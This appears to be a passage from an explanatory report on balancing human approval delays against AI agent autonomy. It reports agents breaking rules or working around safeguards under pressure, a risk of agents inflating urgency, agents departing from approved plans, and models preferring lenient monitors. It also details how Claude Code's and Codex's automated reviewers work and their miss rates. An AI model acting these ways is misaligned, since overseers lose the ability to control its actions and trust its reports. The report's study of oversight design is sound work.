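Asking still helped. Four of the models identified the cause 70% to 81% of the time when they asked. With camera images alone, none of the four did better than always guessing the most common cause. But this depended on the person using the same words as the list of possible causes. When the script described the problem as a bystander might, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. A model that misunderstands an answer may need to ask again, which would add a second wait.

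A robot can sometimes avoid waiting for an answer by checking another source. One robot's force sensors recorded almost everything needed to explain why it had dropped an object. Reading the sensors carried a penalty of 0.5, and it was the best choice for four of the six models when the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more. The other two models could not make good use of the readings.

The models were small by late-2026 standards, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and each faced only 35 or 36 test cases per type of failure. Leading models may do better. The penalty for asking was also only a number in the instructions, and nothing got worse while the robot waited. The formula can include delay, however. If a question carries a penalty of 3 for the person's attention and each minute of waiting adds 0.5, a model that is right 32% of the time should ask only if it expects an answer within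 4.6 minutes.

Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on the model's measured accuracy and the stated costs, not on the model's confidence. Ordinary software could do this by testing the model in advance and calculating the threshold. That would work best for repeated decisions, such as diagnosing a dropped object, because an organisation can collect enough past cases to know how often the model is right.

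### Breaking rules under pressure

A model that asks too often wastes time, but one that breaks a rule to save time removes the protection the rule was meant to give. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave when following the rules prevents them from finishing a task. Each model had a permitted tool and a forbidden one that simulated something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. The permitted tool kept failing while messages increased the pressure, for example by shortening a deadline or threatening a financial loss.

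On average, the models used the forbidden tool in about 47% of scenarios under pressure, compared with about 19% without pressure. The rate under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, the average rose by about 17 percentage points.

These averages combine deadlines with other kinds of pressure, so they do not show how much of the increase came from time alone. The models date from 2025, and the benchmark counted uses of a forbidden tool, which is more serious than skipping a routine question. But every scenario forced the model to choose between failing the task and breaking a rule, which is the choice Microsoft's draft addresses. Results varied widely between models, which suggests that training can strongly affect how they choose.

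Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of the cases the company reviewed, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This conflicts with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which states that reporting failure is much better than getting around a safeguard.

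Anthropic was reviewing cases where something had gone wrong, which would not include the many times Claude stopped as it should, so the report doesn't show that Claude works around most of the restrictions it meets. It also doesn't show that Claude was trying to save time. A model may work around a restriction because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, whether or not anything is urgent.

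Some of these actions happened during evaluations, where a model may assume that nothing is real. Mowshowitz quotes a rule from OpenAI's updated Model Spec that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

An experiment could test the effect of delay by giving a model the same task many times and changing only how long approval takes and how fast the situation gets worse. If the model skipped approval more often when answers were slow, even though the situation was stable, it would be avoiding the wait itself. If it skipped approval only when delay did harm, it would be making the trade-off that the formal models describe, though it might still be breaking a rule.

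### Learning to plead urgency

Many approval rules make an exception for emergencies, which gives a model a way to avoid asking. Suppose an agent may skip approval whenever it reports that waiting would do more than a certain amount of harm. If its training rewards finishing tasks quickly, reports just above that limit will earn more reward than reports just below it. Training would then strengthen whatever reasoning led to the higher reports. The model could develop a habit of overestimating urgency without intending to deceive anyone.

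Checking some of the agent's reports afterwards would help deter exaggeration. If skipping approval adds 1 to the agent's training score and reviewers check 5% of its claims, the penalty for a false claim has to be above 20 for exaggeration to lower the expected score. But an agent that misjudged an emergency by mistake would receive the same penalty. A very large penalty could train the agent not to report real emergencies, so reviewers would also need to penalise it for failing to report them.

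It is also hard to tell whether a claim of urgency was false. If the agent restarts the web service immediately, nobody finds out how long the service would have lasted. An organisation could check by delaying a random sample of supposedly urgent actions, chosen from cases where a short delay could do little harm. If an agent predicted a crash within five minutes in 20 such cases and only four services crashed in that time, the organisation would know that the agent had overstated the urgency. This would not work for the most dangerous emergencies, where no responsible person would delay the action to test the agent.

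Urgency can also influence the person who answers. An administrator who reads that the service will crash in two minutes may approve the restart without checking for a payment run. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment missed more conflicts under time pressure, so a false deadline could get a bad proposal approved even when the approval step works as designed. An agent might learn this if mentioning a deadline got it faster approvals.

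Anthropic prohibits Claude from manipulating users against their own interests by "creating false urgency", and businesses that build products on Claude cannot lift this ban. Anthropic also wants Claude to be sceptical when others claim that something is urgent, which matters when one agent passes a request to another. The ban on manipulation applies most clearly to deliberate pressure. A model that sincerely overestimates the danger would instead fall short of Anthropic's requirement that Claude convey no more confidence than it has.

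The evidence that models will learn to use urgency as an excuse is indirect. The benchmark results show that pressure can lead models to break rules, and the robot study shows that a model's stated confidence can be useless, but neither tested whether models invent or exaggerate emergencies. Even so, the risk is serious enough that an agent should have to support a claim of urgency with facts that other software can check. If the web service is using 70% of its memory and that is rising by two percentage points a minute, other software can calculate that the memory will run out in about 15 minutes.

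## How can the delay be cut while keeping human control?

Reviewing took only four of the twenty minutes in the restart example, so designers can save more time by having the person decide earlier, decide later or decide on fewer actions than by speeding up the review. Each change gives up some control.

### Pre-authorisation within limits

Pre-authorisation removes the approval delay entirely, but the person can no longer judge each case. For example, an administrator who permits one restart an hour has no chance to block a restart that would interrupt a payment run, unless the limits already forbid restarts during payment runs.

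Pre-authorisation fails when the limits allow more than their author intended. A purchasing agent that may place orders of up to €1,000 could place 50 orders of €900 overnight and spend €45,000 without breaking its limit, so it also needs a cap on total spending. A limit's wording can also leave gaps. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide for Claude Code that a rule permitting one narrow command can let through a destructive variation. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning in a certain way can also miss the same command written differently.

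### Approving a plan instead of each step

If a job has ten steps that need approval and each answer takes five minutes, approving the whole plan at once cuts the wait from 50 minutes to five. The person no longer checks each step, so the protection depends on whether the agent follows the plan.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to declare a plan, then carry it out with no software enforcing it. In three of the four test environments, 12% to 45% of runs completed the declared steps in order, depending on the model. The models followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, one model followed 32% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 4% of those with more than ten. The test allowed extra actions between the steps, so even a run that passed could include an action nobody had approved.

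Reminding an agent of its plan helps somewhat. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and improved results. But the model may ignore a reminder. Oota and colleagues also tested software that enforced the plan's structure, which raised success on simulated household tasks from 48% to 92%. Enforcing the order of steps does not check what the agent does within each one, so the software should also ask for permission again when an action goes beyond what the person approved.

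Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a planning mode in Claude Code, in which the agent can usually read files and propose changes but can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. The user can then either approve each edit or let an automated check review the agent's actions, so some protection remains if the agent departs from the plan.

### Acting first and undoing later

Letting the agent act before a person approves removes the wait, but the person can then only correct mistakes, not prevent them, and only while the action can still be reversed.

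Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

- Someone has a complete record of how things were before.
- Whoever is responsible for undoing the action can restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Publishing a customer list and then deleting it fails the third condition, even with a perfect backup. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class where exact restoration is possible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI model, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 and were more cautious for 67.

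Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. In one test, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved later changes to other paragraphs, but could not resolve conflicting edits to the same text. A longer undo period therefore gives the person more time to respond, but others can build more on the mistake before it is undone.

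*Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to undo an agent's actions in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer. Software can instead keep the agent's changes separate until they pass a check. The system described in *Cordon* (2026) does this and could discard unwanted changes in a median of about four milliseconds. This suits file edits, but a payment has no effect until the money leaves, so it still has to wait for the check.

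### Taking a safe interim step

An interim action, like a short trading halt, reduces the harm done while the agent waits for approval but does not shorten the wait. The person gives up control over one small step but still makes the main decision. The method fails if the step itself does harm or if its effect ends before the person responds. For example, a second copy of the failing web service may have the same memory fault and eventually fail too. There must also be a limit on how often the agent can repeat the step, as with the Electric Elves' postponements.

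### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer checks actions in place of a person and sends the person only some of the actions it does not approve. Most actions then wait only for a software check, which takes much less time than a person needs to notice, reach and review a request. The person no longer decides on the actions the reviewer allows.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic, the software handles each action in this order, with a few exceptions:

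1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval.
2. It allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach.

Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any command, such as permission to run any Python program, because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

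In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It did not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong argument could not influence it. It also did not receive the contents of files and web pages the agent had read, which might contain misleading instructions. Adding this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. But without it, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job it proposes to delete.

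The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

One built-in rule has no exceptions in auto mode. The classifier should always block attempts to send private code or passwords to an unapproved outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic lets organisations add other absolute rules. The classifier also blocks many other risky actions by default, such as changing a live system or deleting large amounts of cloud storage, but it can allow them if the user specifically asked for them. A request to "clean up" a project is too vague to authorise overwriting its shared history.

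If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions manually. Approving the pending action turns auto mode back on. The March version ended the run if nobody was there to ask. Anthropic now lets the agent continue without the blocked action. If the check produces no verdict, the software refuses the action.

### How often it is wrong

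The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the case again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| Test | Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
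| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

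If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If a person had to review every block, five out of six reviews would be of false alarms. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, so after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

An agent is unlikely to reach the limit of three blocks in a row by chance. If false alarms were independent, the chance that any three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million. A run of three therefore suggests a common cause, such as an agent that keeps trying something dangerous or a classifier that lacks information about the company's systems. The limit of 20 blocks per session is easier to reach by chance, because 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 false alarms on average.

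In a later Anthropic experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. The safety company Apollo Research also tested it later, on artificial cases designed to find its weaknesses. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Each test used different cases, so these figures don't show steady progress from the 17% in March.

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action, but it is a clearer improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks.

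### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

An automated reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged an action safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work in the same conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Presenting the action in a new conversation largely avoided the problem, which supports using a separate reviewer, as Claude Code does.

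Starting a new conversation does not remove errors that models share because of similar training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one statement followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the models were worth with the formula

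effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten agreeing models provided only about 3.5 models' worth of independent evidence, and that using different model families did not eliminate the shared errors.

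Neither study tested reviewers of agents' actions, but the same calculation shows how much correlated errors could matter. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss about 3% of those actions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss about 8%. Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. For a payment, ordinary software could check the account number against the supplier's records without relying on any model's judgement.

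The agent should not choose its own reviewer. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose who would monitor them. Most preferred an AI to a human, and some cited the delay a human would cause. When offered several levels of human monitor, the models switched between the AI and the most junior human and rarely chose a stricter monitor. The paper concludes that they preferred whichever monitor was most lenient.

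### A rival approach

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reading and project edits | Requests that go beyond the sandbox's limits |
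| What it receives | User's messages, proposed actions and project instructions | User's messages, the agent's updates, its actions and their results |
| After repeated refusals | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current task after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Actions beyond the user's wishes missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

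Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in human approvals with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those, so only three actions required a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. The sandbox's limits do not depend on a model's judgement, but the reviewer never checks what the agent does inside them.

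The two sets of error rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to judge which reviewer is better. Anthropic also paid for a direct comparison of how well the two products resist misleading instructions in the material an agent reads. It reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for Anthropic's models and 19% for OpenAI's. Claude's advantage therefore came almost entirely from the models, while OpenAI's reviewer made a much larger difference than Anthropic's in this test, cutting successful attempts by about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

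### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. They must be able to override or reverse a system's output and stop the system in a safe state, but the article does not generally require them to approve each action. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

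This leaves room for pre-authorisation, undo periods and automated reviewers, as long as people can still supervise the system effectively. An automated reviewer cannot replace those people, because the rule requires human oversight. A stop button may not be enough if pressing it leaves a vehicle in the middle of an intersection.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each takes five minutes on average to answer, with independent and memoryless response times. Getting both answers then takes an average of 7.5 minutes if the system asks them at the same time, and ten if it asks one after the other. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow the system's operator to be one of the two and state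 that the check should not create unnecessary burdens.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The other oversight requirements still apply.

None of these requirements applies yet. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws.

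### A suspicious transfer at 3 a.m.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an AI agent guards a company's payments. At 3:00 a.m., it notices a €200,000 transfer to an unfamiliar account, which the bank will send at 3:05. The agent estimates a 10% chance that the transfer is fraudulent. If it is, the company will lose all the money once the bank sends it. Blocking a genuine payment would cost €10,000 in penalties, and delaying one by 30 minutes would cost €200. The finance manager has a 10% chance of answering within five minutes and a 60% chance within 30, and always answers correctly.

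If the agent must ask before acting on the transfer, the company loses the money whenever the transfer is fraudulent and the manager does not answer in time. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.90 × €200,000 = €18,000. Blocking the transfer outright prevents the fraud but has a 90% chance of stopping a genuine payment, for an expected loss of €9,000.

The agent could instead hold the transfer for 30 minutes and alert the manager. The hold has an expected cost of 0.90 × €200 = €180, and there is a 40% chance that nobody answers. The result then depends on what the agent does at 3:30:

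| What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Asks and leaves the transfer alone while waiting | €18,000 |
| Blocks the transfer outright | €9,000 |
| Holds it for 30 minutes, then releases it if nobody answers | €8,180 |
| Holds it for 30 minutes, then blocks it if nobody answers | €3,780 |

The hold works best when the agent blocks the transfer if nobody replies, because fraud would do much more damage than a missed payment. If the chance of fraud were below about 4.8%, releasing the transfer would be the better default. The company has to authorise both the hold and the final block in advance, because the agent may be unable to reach anyone at 3:30.

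The advantage depends on how likely the manager is to answer. If the manager's phone is off, holding and then blocking has an expected loss of €9,180, slightly worse than blocking immediately. Alerting a second manager who is equally likely to answer, independently of the first, would reduce the chance that neither answers to 16% and the expected loss to €1,620.

The hold also depends on the managers answering accurately. With one manager, it is no better than an immediate block if the manager is wrong 30% of the time. Nine out of ten of these alerts would be false alarms, so an agent that sent several every night could make the managers careless enough to be wrong that often.
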